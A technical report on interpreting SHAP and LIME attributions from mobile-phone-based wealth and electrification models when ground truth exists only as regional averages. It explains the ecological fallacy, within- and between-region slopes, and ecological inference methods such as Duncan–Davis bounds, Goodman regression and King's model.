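# Checking explanations of individual-level predictions when the truth is known only for regions

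## Individual predictions and regional truth

Mobile phone operators record every call and text message for billing. Each record includes the time, the location and the length of any call, but not the content. Researchers use these records to estimate living conditions in countries where surveys are rare. A program first summarizes the records as features, numbers such as calls per week or the share of calls that go abroad. A predictive model then uses the features to estimate something the records do not contain, such as wealth or access to electricity.

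*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) predicts the wealth of individual phone subscribers in Togo and three other countries, using around 2,000 features per subscriber. Other projects have used predictions of this kind to draw poverty maps and to decide who is eligible for social protection. The researchers could train their models on individual survey answers because respondents had agreed to have their answers matched with their phone records. A subscriber who has not agreed to this can still receive a predicted score, but the only wealth figure available may be the average for their district.

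*Explainability in Practice* (State, Salat and colleagues, 2022) used call and text traffic to predict the electrification rate around each cell tower in Senegal, although its census figures were rates for whole communes.

The model makes a prediction for each subscriber or tower, and the region is a district or commune. The regional truth is the average or rate that a census or survey gives for a region. It can show that a model's predictions are too high for a whole district, but not that the model has ranked two neighbours in the wrong order. When an applicant who was refused assistance wants to know why the score was low, the answer ("few calls abroad, small top-ups") comes from a feature attribution. Nobody has a measurement of the applicant's wealth with which to check the score, let alone the reasons for it.

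### Why outcomes stay regional

Part of the explanation is that surveys of living standards are expensive. Aiken and colleagues note that many low- and middle-income countries lack timely and reliable data as a result. A survey of a few thousand households cannot cover millions of subscribers. A census reaches nearly everyone, but it is infrequent and asks few questions about money. Senegal's 2013 census, for example, asked households about their source of lighting, which is a usable sign of access to electricity but a poor measure of income.

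Confidentiality accounts for much of the rest. Census offices generally promise not to expose any household, so they publish tables for areas. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, also cite data collection and privacy as the reasons statistical agencies often report demographic, economic and health data only in aggregate. The phone records are protected too. In Senegal, the operator, Sonatel, anonymised them, and its partner Orange aggregated them to traffic between towers before any outside researcher saw them. So even someone with the full census file could not have matched a household to a phone.

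### SHAP and LIME

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction, so a model with $d$ features yields $d$ attributions for every subscriber. In a linear model, they can be read almost directly from the coefficients. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have too many parameters for this, so explaining their predictions requires general methods. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

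SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Imagine revealing a subscriber's features one at a time. Before the first one, the best guess at the model's output is its average prediction over all subscribers. Each new feature moves that guess up or down. The size of the move can depend on what has come before, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. In symbols, the attribution of feature $j$ for unit $i$ is

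$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v_i(S \cup \{j\}) - v_i(S)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v_i(S)$ is the expected prediction for unit $i$ when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

Suppose a model predicts wealth scores from two features, calls abroad and top-ups. The average predicted score is 40, and one subscriber's is 60. The expected score is 50 given only this subscriber's calls abroad, and 46 given only the top-ups. If the calls come first, they add 10 and the top-ups add the remaining 10. If the top-ups come first, they add 6 and the calls add 14. Averaging over the two orders gives 12 for the calls and 8 for the top-ups.

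The two attributions add up to 20, the distance from the average to this subscriber's score. This holds in general:

$$f(x_i) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_{ij},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the prediction and the baseline $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee use the name "local accuracy" for this sum property; other authors write "efficiency" or "completeness". It also survives averaging. Within a region, the average prediction equals the baseline plus the regional averages of the attributions. Regional truth can therefore say something about the total. The sum property puts no restriction on how that total splits among the features, and the split is the part that an explanation is for.

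The formula leaves open what to assume about the features outside $S$. The marginal version, which many papers call "interventional", draws their values from the whole population. The conditional version draws them only from units that resemble this one on the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and suggested the marginal one as an approximation that is easier to compute. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but phone features are not, because people who call a lot tend to text a lot.

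*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which two yes/no features always agree, each value occurs half the time, and the model outputs the first feature. For a unit with the value 1, the marginal version gives the first feature 1/2 and the second 0. The conditional version gives each 1/4, because each feature's value determines the other's. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) reports the same effect with real data. A fitted diabetes model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional version gave the other seven non-zero attributions.

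For a linear model $f(x_i) = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_{ij}$ the marginal version reduces to

$$\phi_{ij} = b_j\,(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j),$$

the coefficient times the distance of the unit's value from the average. The baseline is then $b_0 + \sum_j b_j \bar{x}_j$. (Lundberg and Lee print the bare intercept as the baseline, which is right only when every feature has mean zero.) If each call abroad is worth half a point and the average subscriber makes 12, someone who makes 20 receives +4 for that feature and someone who makes 2 receives −5. The coefficient is the same for both. Li (2025), in *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, warns against reading maps of SHAP values as maps of regression coefficients for this reason: a positive value can come from a feature that lowers the prediction, in a place where the feature happens to be below average.

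LIME, the older of the two methods, approximates the model near the case being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies of the case, run the model on each, and weight the copies by their closeness to the original. They then fit a linear model with a few features to the weighted predictions, and its coefficients are the explanation. When the features enter as plain numbers, a LIME coefficient is roughly a local slope, so in the example above it would be about half a point per call for both subscribers, whereas SHAP gives +4 and −5. In its usual form, LIME has no counterpart to the sum property. Its results also depend on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses. If the model bends sharply even near the case, no linear model will fit well, but the analyst can measure and report the fit.

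### Three ways to read an attribution

Suppose SHAP gives a subscriber +4 for calls abroad. People interpret such a number as describing the model, an association in the population, or a cause. SHAP calculates the number the same way in each case, but the three interpretations need very different evidence to support them.

As a statement about the model, it means that this input raised this prediction by 4 points relative to the baseline. Anyone with access to the model and a set of inputs to compare with can check this without outcome data, by changing the input and running the model again. Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on the grounds that the inputs cause the model's output, which implies nothing about what causes what outside the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tried both versions on a model of loan defaults.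 They set each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and the predicted risk fell much further when they used the order given by the marginal version.

Even for a single prediction, an attribution depends on choices such as the baseline and the treatment of absent features. Two correct attributions of the same prediction can differ because these choices slightly change the question being answered. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They ask authors to report both choices along with the numbers.

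If +4 describes an association, then subscribers who call abroad more often really are wealthier, perhaps after allowing for their other features. Supporting that claim requires outcomes and features for the same units, or an assumption strong enough to stand in for them. Researchers often go from describing the model to describing the population without noticing. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. It found that 42.5% of them treated the explanations as evidence about the data, compared with 16.1% in the leading journals. It also simulated 81 datasets with known relationships. The explanations matched those relationships only when predictive accuracy was high, and even then not always, mainly because correlated features let equally accurate models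 divide the credit differently.

That result is a bigger problem for the phone model than for most models. Without individual outcomes, nobody can compute its accuracy for individuals, so nobody can check even the necessary condition.

A model fitted to regional figures will carry regional relationships into both the conditional and the marginal versions of SHAP. The conditional version accounts for correlations among the inputs in the population, but the outcome enters only through the fitted model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend the conditional version when the aim is to understand the data. In their simulation, a drug response depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and ranking genes by the conditional version recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the marginal one. But their model had learned from each patient's response rather than from regional figures.

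Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, they argue that suitably designed interpretations can be used to learn about the world through a model, which they distinguish from auditing the model itself. Their argument relies on a good model approximating the distribution of the outcome given the features. They add that without further assumptions, such interpretations reveal only associations. For the phone model, the argument does not establish even associations, because it is an open question whether the model approximates that distribution for individuals at all.

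Read causally, +4 would mean that calling abroad more makes the subscriber richer, which hardly anyone would believe. The mistake is easier to make with electricity. Features built from text messages mattered a great deal in the Senegal model, but electricity makes it easier to keep a phone charged, and literacy may go with both. A causal reading needs an experiment, a natural event that works like one, or a defensible account of which variables influence which. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of SHAP that take such an account as input, and notes that none is available in the vast majority of applications. The sign of an attribution can also mislead. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a carbohydrate-rich breakfast receives a negative attribution in a health prediction, probably because the model uses the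 breakfast to correct for its effect on another input. It would be wrong to infer from the sign that the breakfast was healthy.

### Two statistical problems

Statisticians met the gap between regions and individuals long before anyone modelled phone records, and they met it from two directions.

Ecological inference is the attempt to learn individual-level relationships from regional averages alone. Suppose 40% of the people in a district use mobile money and 30% have electricity at home. If everyone with electricity uses mobile money, then 75% of users and no non-users have electricity. If nobody with electricity uses mobile money, then no users and 50% of non-users have it. The district figures are the same in both cases. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) likewise notes that neighbourhood data can be consistent with divergent individual associations. Data from more districts help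 only with an assumption about how the districts resemble one another. The usual assumption is coarsening at random, which means that, given covariates, a group's average outcome in a region is unrelated to the group's share of the region's population. According to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026), every method of ecological inference fails if this assumption does.

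Small-area estimation works in the opposite direction, using individual outcomes to estimate regional averages. A national survey has measured outcomes for some individuals, but many districts have few respondents or none. To estimate the average for each district, statisticians use a model that combines the survey with data covering the whole country, such as a census.

Which problem a phone model resembles depends on what its makers hold.

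| Data in hand | For regional averages | For how features relate to individual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Regional averages of features and outcomes | Already measured | Ecological inference |
| Features for every unit, outcomes for regions only | Already measured | Ecological inference, with the spread of features inside each region known |
| Features for every unit, and a survey that nobody can match to phones | Small-area estimation | Still ecological inference |
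| Features for every unit, and survey answers matched to some subscribers' records | Small-area estimation | Direct estimation among the matched subscribers |

The Senegal towers fall in the second row. Their situation is somewhat better than the classic ecological problem, because the analyst can run the model on every unit and compare the average prediction in each region with the regional truth. But the analyst still cannot tell from every subscriber's calls which subscribers are wealthy. In the third row, individual outcomes exist but do not help with attributions, because they belong to people whose phone use is unknown.

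One project can face both problems. A ministry that wants a poverty map needs good district averages, and a model that misplaces people within a district may be adequate if its errors cancel. If the ministry also uses the scores to choose who receives a payment, those errors matter even when they cancel in the district average.

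## Why regional and individual relationships differ

A relationship found across regions may be weaker among individuals, or reversed. For example, if the districts of a country where people send the most texts are also the best electrified, it doesn't follow that people who text more are more likely to have electricity. Assuming that a regional relationship holds for individuals is called the ecological fallacy ("ecological" means that the data describe areas or groups).

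### Robinson's census correlations

Sociologists studying voting, crime and birth rates had long correlated figures for areas to learn about individuals, because they had no individual data. The standard demonstration that regional and individual correlations can differ is Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. It calculated both for the same people, the 97 million US residents aged ten or over in the 1930 census.

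The census counted 16.3% of Black residents and 2.7% of white residents as illiterate. Treating race and illiteracy as yes/no properties of each person gives a correlation of 0.203. Robinson then correlated the percentage of Black residents with the percentage of illiterate residents across the 48 states and across the nine divisions into which the Census Bureau groups them. He did the same for foreign birth and illiteracy.

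| | Individuals | 48 states | 9 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and illiteracy | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Foreign birth and illiteracy | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlations for race have the same sign throughout, but the regional ones are about four times as large. For foreign birth, even the sign is wrong. Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate as people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. (Robinson worked from faulty state data here. The corrected figure is about −0.46, which is still negative.)

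A state's two percentages come from the row and column totals of a table, but the individual correlation depends on the cells inside it, and many different sets of cells fit the same totals. Robinson concluded that regional correlations cannot validly substitute for individual ones. Most later statisticians have been less strict and have tried to work out when the substitution is safe.

### The Wallace vote

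In the 1968 US presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* compares Wallace's share of the voting-age population in each county with the Black share of that population. Wallace did worse in counties with a larger Black share in South Carolina, but better in such counties in neighboring North Carolina.

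The simplest way to infer how Black residents voted is to fit a line to the county results and extend it to an imaginary county where everyone is Black. In South Carolina, this suggests that Black voters did not support Wallace, but in North Carolina it suggests that they supported him more than white voters did, which is absurd. In an academic survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him.

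White support for Wallace varied, and in North Carolina it was highest where more of the population was Black. Suppose, using invented figures, that 25% of white residents vote for Wallace in a county that is 10% Black, and 40% do in a county that is 30% Black. If no Black residents vote for him, his share of the whole population is 22.5% in the first county and 28% in the second. The South Carolina line happens to lead to the right conclusion about Black voters, but an analyst with only the county figures couldn't tell which of the two lines to trust.

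### Slopes within and between regions

A little algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. Let $x_{ig}$ be a feature of unit $i$ in region $g$, such as a subscriber's texts per day, and $Y_{ig}$ the unit's outcome. Write $\bar{x}_g$ and $\bar{Y}_g$ for the regional averages, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{Y}$ for the overall averages, and $n_g$ for the number of units in the region. A unit's distance from the overall average is its distance from its regional average plus the regional average's distance from the overall one. Multiplying these out for $x$ and $Y$ and adding up over all units gives

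$$\sum_{g,i}(x_{ig}-\bar{x})(Y_{ig}-\bar{Y}) = \underbrace{\sum_{g,i}(x_{ig}-\bar{x}_g)(Y_{ig}-\bar{Y}_g)}_{W_{xY}} + \underbrace{\sum_{g} n_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})(\bar{Y}_g-\bar{Y})}_{B_{xY}}.$$

The cross terms vanish because deviations from a regional average sum to zero within the region. Dividing both sides by the number of units gives the covariance as the sum of a within-region part and a between-region part. The variance of $x$ splits in the same way, into $W_{xx}$ and $B_{xx}$.

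Each part has its own slope. The within-region slope, $b_W = W_{xY}/W_{xx}$, measures how the outcome changes with the feature among units of the same region. The between-region slope, $b_B = B_{xY}/B_{xx}$, measures how the regional average of the outcome changes with the regional average of the feature. Someone who had all the individual data and ignored the borders would get the pooled slope:

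$$b_P = \frac{W_{xY}+B_{xY}}{W_{xx}+B_{xx}} = (1-\lambda)\,b_W + \lambda\,b_B, \qquad \lambda = \frac{B_{xx}}{W_{xx}+B_{xx}}.$$

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two, where the weight on $b_B$ is $\lambda$, the share of the feature's variation that lies between regions. Regional averages determine only $b_B$. Individual phone records also determine $W_{xx}$ and $\lambda$, because they show how the feature varies within each region, but calculating $W_{xY}$ still requires individual outcomes.

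A simple model makes the two slopes differ by a known amount. Let the outcome depend on the unit's own value and on the regional average:

$$Y_{ig} = a + \beta x_{ig} + \gamma \bar{x}_g.$$

Within a region, $\bar{x}_g$ is constant, so the within-region slope is $\beta$. Averaging the equation over a region gives $\bar{Y}_g = a + (\beta+\gamma)\bar{x}_g$, so the between-region slope is $\beta+\gamma$. The pooled slope is $\beta+\lambda\gamma$. The three slopes are equal when $\gamma$ is zero.

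Suppose the average of $x$ is 2, 4 and 6 in three regions. Each region has two units, whose values of $x$ are 1 below and 1 above the regional average. For each unit, $Y = 10 + 2x - 3\bar{x}_g$, where $\bar{x}_g$ is the average of $x$ in its region.

| Region | Average $x$ | $x$ of the two units | $Y$ of the two units | Average $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 and 3 | 6 and 10 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 8 | 6 |
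| C | 6 | 5 and 7 | 2 and 6 | 4 |

In every region, the unit whose $x$ is higher by 2 has a $Y$ that is higher by 4, so the within-region slope is 2. From one region to the next, average $x$ rises by 2 and average $Y$ falls by 2, so the between-region slope is −1. For the pooled slope, the sums are $W_{xx}=6$, $W_{xY}=12$, $B_{xx}=16$ and $B_{xY}=-16$, which gives

$$b_P = \frac{12-16}{6+16} = -\frac{2}{11}.$$

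The weighted average gives the same result. With $\lambda = 16/22 = 8/11$, it is $\tfrac{3}{11}\times 2 + \tfrac{8}{11}\times(-1) = -\tfrac{2}{11}$.

An analyst with only the regional averages would see three points exactly on a line with slope −1. The values $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=-3$ produce that line, and so do $\beta=-1$ and $\gamma=0$, or $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=-1$. In the last case a unit's own $x$ makes no difference. More regions would not distinguish these cases, since they would fall on the same line.

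Iversen (1973), in *Recovering Individual Data in the Presence of Group and Individual Effects*, ran into the same problem with yes/no variables. His example was whether people in each US state lived in towns and whether they were in the labour force. He modelled the labour-force rates of urban and rural residents as separate linear functions of the state's urban share. The two functions have four parameters, but the state totals determine only three combinations of them. As Iversen put it, "our problem is solved neither by more nor better observations" of the same kind.

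A model can also fit regional data well and still be wrong about individuals. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina, 2015) gives an example with two polling stations. At one, 20% of the electorate are men and turnout is 70%. At the other, 60% are men and turnout is 40%. A line through these two points implies that 10% of men and 85% of women vote. But men vote more than women at both stations: 75% against 69% at the first, and 50% against 25% at the second. The line is wrong because it attributes the whole drop in turnout to the larger share of men, when both sexes vote less at the second station.

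In other words, coarsening at random fails here. Gnaldi and colleagues point out that such a failure cannot be detected from the regional data, because least squares always produces residuals that are uncorrelated with the predictors.

### Which individual relationship?

The three-region example has two individual-level slopes, 2 and −2/11, which are easy to confuse. Robinson compared his regional correlations with the pooled correlation, which ignores state borders. Later researchers reanalysed the same census data with models that let illiteracy vary from state to state. Gnaldi and colleagues report that these models fitted much better and gave a substantially different picture of race and illiteracy. They also caution against treating the individual correlation as a fixed fact that the regional correlation has missed.

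Which slope matters depends on which applicants are being compared. A ministry that ranks applicants from the whole country on one feature is using something like the pooled slope. If it sets a quota for each district and ranks applicants within each district, the within-region slope applies. In the example, the two rankings would run in opposite directions.

Gaps of this sort also appear in real data. Steel, Tranmer and Holt (2006), in *Unravelling Ecological Analysis*, studied personal income in Adelaide using the 1991 Australian census. They had averages for 1,711 collection districts, each with about 450 people aged 15 or over, and a one per cent sample of households for comparison. They ran the same regression at the district and individual levels, with thirteen characteristics as predictors.

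| Coefficient for annual income (Australian dollars) | Individuals | Districts |
|---|---|---|
| Has a degree | 8,472 | 21,700 |
| Manual occupation | 9,192 | 1,457 |
| Aged 20–29 | −3,530 | 2,027 |
| Born in the UK | 1,146 | 2,691 |

The district regression explained 88% of the variation in average income, while the individual regression explained 50% of the variation in personal income. When Steel and colleagues used the district equation to predict individuals' incomes, it explained 31% of the variation. An equation learned from regions can therefore keep much of its predictive power for individuals even when several of its coefficients are badly off, so decent individual predictions don't guarantee that the explanations are correct.

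### Sorting, confounding and context

In the algebra, $\gamma$ is simply the difference between the two slopes. Several processes can produce such a difference.

One reason is sorting, where people who differ in ways that affect the outcome end up living in different regions. *Estimating the likelihood of fallacious ecological inference* (Owen and Grofman, 1997) gives the example of American cities where a larger share of Black residents are poor in precincts with more Black residents. If poorer Black voters are more likely to support a Black Democratic candidate, that candidate's support among Black voters will rise with the Black share of the precinct, even if nobody's vote depends on who their neighbours are.

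Confounding by region can make two regional averages correlate even when the two variables are unrelated among people within each region. Suppose the electricity grid follows the coast, and people on the coast text more because mobile coverage is better there. Districts with more texting will then also have higher rates of electrification, but within a coastal district, someone who hardly texts is as likely to have electricity as anyone else.

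A contextual effect is an effect of the regional average itself, beyond the effect of the unit's own value. *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology* (Morgenstern, 1995) uses the standard example, the effect of living in a poor area on a person's risk of disease when their own poverty is held fixed. The mechanism is clear for infectious diseases, because a person's risk depends on how many of their contacts are infected. Something similar could happen with phones, because a mobile money account is more useful when the neighbours have one.

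These processes have different practical consequences. If mobile money has a contextual effect, a programme that signs up half a district might benefit people who never open an account. If the pattern comes from sorting, the programme would not help those people. But all three processes can produce the same $\gamma$, even in a regression on complete individual data that includes both $x$ and its regional average. Owen and Grofman acknowledge this and treat a precinct's racial composition as a surrogate for many other variables.

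The Wallace vote could involve any mixture of them. White voters in heavily Black counties may have been reacting to their neighbours' new voting rights, which would be a contextual effect. These counties also had a different history from other counties. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* suggests comparing counties where a similar share of the population was enslaved in 1860, because that share predicts both the later Black population and the Wallace vote. But counties with similar shares in 1860 also had similar Black populations later, so little variation is left to compare.

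Adjusting for some of the characteristics by which people sort themselves into districts may not bring district coefficients closer to individual ones. Steel and colleagues adjusted district figures for Adelaide using five age and housing variables, such as renting from the government, that differed sharply between districts. The adjustment removed about half of the clustering, but the average distance between district and individual coefficients rose slightly, from 4,533 to 4,771 dollars.

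Owen and Grofman show that a straight line fitted to precinct data gives good estimates of how two groups vote if contextual effects are small, or if most voters live in precincts made up almost entirely of one group. In an all-white precinct, for example, the precinct's vote is the white vote. If precincts are instead spread evenly from all-Black to all-white, the error in the estimated gap between the groups is one third of the sum of the two groups' contextual effects, so it is zero when those effects are equal and opposite.

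Strong racial segregation makes this result useful for US voting cases. It is less useful for phone features, because no district consists entirely of heavy texters. Even in Adelaide's small districts, Steel and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.04 between residents of the same district for having a degree. In segregated precincts, the line recovers how each group votes on average where its members live, but it does not separate the effect of belonging to the group from the effect of living there.

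### Moving the borders

The slopes also depend on where the borders run. Place the six units of the example around a lake, in this order:

| Position around the lake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| $Y$ | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Original region | A | A | C | C | B | B |

Suppose every border moves along by one position, so that the new regions contain positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. Each unit keeps its $x$ and $Y$. The regional averages of $x$ are again 2, 4 and 6, but those of $Y$ are now 5, 6 and 7. The between-region slope changes from −1 to +1/2, and the within-region slope changes from 2 to −2. The pooled slope is still −2/11 because it does not depend on the borders.

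Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Results can change when borders are redrawn between areas of about the same size, as in the lake example (the zoning effect), or when larger or smaller areas are used (the scale effect). Robinson's table shows the scale effect, since both regional correlations are stronger for nine divisions than for 48 states.

Robinson explained this with a version of the covariance split for correlations. If $r$ is the individual correlation, $r_W$ the average correlation within regions, and $\eta_x^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ the shares of variance that lie between regions, then the regional correlation is

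$$r_B = \frac{r - r_W\sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}}{\eta_x\,\eta_Y}.$$

In the original three regions, $r$ is −0.13 and $r_W$ is 1, so the formula gives −1. When small areas merge into larger ones, each contains a wider mix of people, so the between-region shares fall and the denominator shrinks. The correlation within areas also tends to rise, which lowers the regional correlation, but Robinson found this effect to be weaker. Intuitively, averaging over many people removes most of the individual variation unrelated to $x$, so the regional points lie closer to a line. A very high regional correlation is therefore weak evidence about individuals.

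Size affects slopes as well. If officials assigned people to regions at random, regional data would give unbiased estimates of the individual slope, because regions would differ only through the chance of who was in them. Real neighbours resemble one another, and Steel and colleagues show that a little resemblance goes a long way. In their model, the slope from regional averages is a mixture of the within-region slope and the slope of the influences that people in a region share. The weight on the shared influences is

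$$w = \frac{n\delta}{1+(n-1)\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of people per region, taken as equal for all regions, and $\delta$ is the correlation between residents of the same region on the feature. With the Adelaide figure of 0.04 for degrees, the weight is 29% for regions of 10 people and 95% for regions of 450. A commune or district has many times more residents than that, so its average reflects almost nothing but the shared influences. A phone model trained on district rates and another trained on commune rates could give the same feature different weights, although both describe the same subscribers.

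### SHAP values for census tracts

All of this also applies to SHAP values computed from a model of areas. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) is a careful example. It covers 83,359 US census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents each. It uses a model built from many decision trees to predict how far a tract's broadband subscription rate falls below the national median. The model's 65 features include median income, the share of adults without a high school diploma and the share of residents over 65.

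The outcome is known for every tract, so Han could test the model's tract-level predictions directly. The model explained 53% of the variation in parts of the country held out from training. Features based on income and education received the largest SHAP values. Grouping tracts by their SHAP values produced three profiles, including one of 12,826 almost entirely rural tracts where rurality and age contributed most to the predicted gap.

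Han claims only that these features are associated with each tract's predicted gap. The paper repeatedly states that the associations are predictive, not causal, and proposes using them to decide where and what to investigate. It also acknowledges that the model has no data on which providers serve a tract, so rurality stands in for terrain, competition and the cost of building networks, which is what this report calls confounding by region.

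The between-region relationship is the right one for an agency choosing tracts for a programme. The agency wants to know what is associated with low subscription in a tract, regardless of whether the association arises from residents' own incomes or from something they share. Morgenstern distinguishes inferences about individual risks from inferences about group rates, and a study of areas is a natural way to make inferences about group rates.

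Reading the same numbers as a description of households would be a mistake. If the tract model were linear with a single feature, its coefficient would be $\beta+\gamma$, and the SHAP value of a tract would be $(\beta+\gamma)(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})$. A large value for low education could reflect a strong link between a household's education and its subscription, but it could also occur without any such link if providers neglect whole neighbourhoods where few people have diplomas.

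Han lists nine limitations, but inference from tracts to households is not among them. The omission is understandable because the paper makes no formal claim about households, but Han comes close to making one when discussing one of the stronger features, which combines a tract's share of elderly residents with its share of renters. Han writes that this feature identifies a population that may lack both digital literacy and stable housing. But a tract can score high on both shares when its elderly residents own their homes and its renters are students. The tract figures come from a survey of individual households, so researchers could in principle check whether elderly renters lack broadband, which no one can do for the people around a cell tower in Senegal.

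## Estimating individual relationships from regional data

Ballots are secret, so experts in US voting-rights cases use precinct results to estimate how Black and white residents voted. Statisticians have proposed many methods for this since the 1950s. Nearly all start from the same arithmetic but differ in their additional assumptions.

### The accounting identity

Divide the people of each region into groups, such as phone owners and everyone else. The region's average outcome is the sum, over the groups, of the group's share of the population times the group's average outcome:

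$$\bar{Y}_g = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{x}_{gk} B_{gk},$$

where $\bar{x}_{gk}$ is the share of region $g$'s people who belong to group $k$, and $B_{gk}$ is the average outcome of those people. This "accounting identity" holds exactly, because it only adds up the same people group by group. With two groups it becomes

$$\bar{Y}_g = \bar{x}_g B_{g1} + (1-\bar{x}_g) B_{g0}.$$

A census supplies $\bar{Y}_g$ and $\bar{x}_g$ but neither of the $B$s, so each region contributes one equation and two unknowns. Adding regions doesn't improve this ratio. With 100 districts, there are 100 equations and 200 unknowns, or 500 unknowns if there are five groups.

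*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* compares this with the central difficulty of causal inference. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody sees both outcomes. Similarly, $B_{g1}$ is the average that the region would have if everyone there belonged to group 1 and behaved as its present members do. A drug trial addresses the missing outcomes by assigning the drug at random, but nobody assigns people to regions at random, so the analyst must either assume something about how the $B$s vary across regions or accept a range of possible values.

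### Duncan–Davis bounds

Duncan and Davis worked out the range in 1953. Their method requires only that the outcome have a minimum and a maximum, as a rate does.

Suppose 80% of a region's people own a phone and 70% have electricity. If every non-owner has electricity, non-owners account for 20 of the 70 percentage points. Owners account for the other 50, so 50/80 = 62.5% of owners have electricity. If no non-owner has it, the owners' rate is 70/80 = 87.5%. The truth for owners must lie between these two figures. For non-owners, the data rule out nothing, and their rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The general formula for group 1 is

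$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar{Y}_g-(1-\bar{x}_g)}{\bar{x}_g}\right) \le B_{g1} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{\bar{Y}_g}{\bar{x}_g}\right).$$

The two rates are also linked by $B_{g1} = 0.875 - 0.25\,B_{g0}$ in this region, so the owners' rate falls by 1 point for every 4 points added to the non-owners' rate. The owners' rate minus the non-owners' rate could be anything from −37.5 to +87.5 points.

These bounds matter for phone models even when no particular feature is in question, because phone records cover only phone owners. A model could correctly predict an average rate of 80% for this region's subscribers even though the rate for the whole region is 70%.

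Averaging the bounds over regions, weighted by the group's size in each, gives bounds for the whole country. The bounds are tight in regions where nearly everyone belongs to one group. Elsewhere they tend to be too wide to use. McCartan and Kuriwaki report that the intervals for different groups almost always overlap in practice. An outcome with no natural limits, such as a wealth score, has no bounds until the analyst sets some.

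### Goodman's regression

Goodman proposed a regression in 1953 that gives a single number instead of a range. It fits a line to the regional points and extends the line to a region where everyone belongs to the group. This is the method that gave a wrong estimate for the Wallace vote in North Carolina.

The method works if a group's average outcome in a region is unrelated to the group's share of the region and to the region's population. This is coarsening at random without any covariates, or "coarsening completely at random". The $B$s may still vary from region to region, as long as they don't vary with the share. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ are the two groups' averages in the whole population, the expected regional outcome is then

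$$E[\bar{Y}_g \mid \bar{x}_g] = \beta_0 + (\beta_1-\beta_0)\,\bar{x}_g.$$

The height of the line estimates $\beta_1$ at $\bar{x}_g = 1$ and $\beta_0$ at $\bar{x}_g = 0$. The regression gives one average per group, not separate values for each region. Goodman warned against taking the assumption for granted. An attribution regression, which replaces group shares with average attributions, needs a similar assumption.

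Real regions rarely consist of one group, so the line usually has to extend well beyond the data. It can then reach impossible values, such as a negative rate, even when the assumption holds. A few unusual regions at the far end can also shift the line a lot. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which half of the members of a small group had the outcome, and Goodman's regression estimated this share almost exactly. They then added one precinct that was 90% group members, all of whom had the outcome. The true average rose only to 53%, but the estimate was more than 40 points too high.

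### King's model

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King combined the Duncan–Davis bounds with Goodman's regression. An announcement on Newswise (1997) also presented the method as the solution to a long-standing problem.

A region's two unknown rates form a point in a square, with $B_{g1}$ on one axis and $B_{g0}$ on the other. The accounting identity confines the point to a line across the square. For the phone owners, the line runs from (0.625, 1) to (0.875, 0). King assumes that the points for all regions come from one bell-shaped distribution, a bivariate normal cut off at the edges of the square. The lines of many regions indicate where the distribution is centred and how far it spreads. The model then estimates each region's point from the part of the distribution that lies along that region's line.

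The model returns estimates for every region, always within the bounds, and averages them to get figures for the whole population. But it assumes that all regions share one distribution, which means a group's expected outcome cannot depend on its share of the region. The model therefore relies on coarsening completely at random, as Goodman's regression does. The bell shape and the bounds make the estimates more precise in small samples when that assumption is true, but they do not protect against error when it is false.

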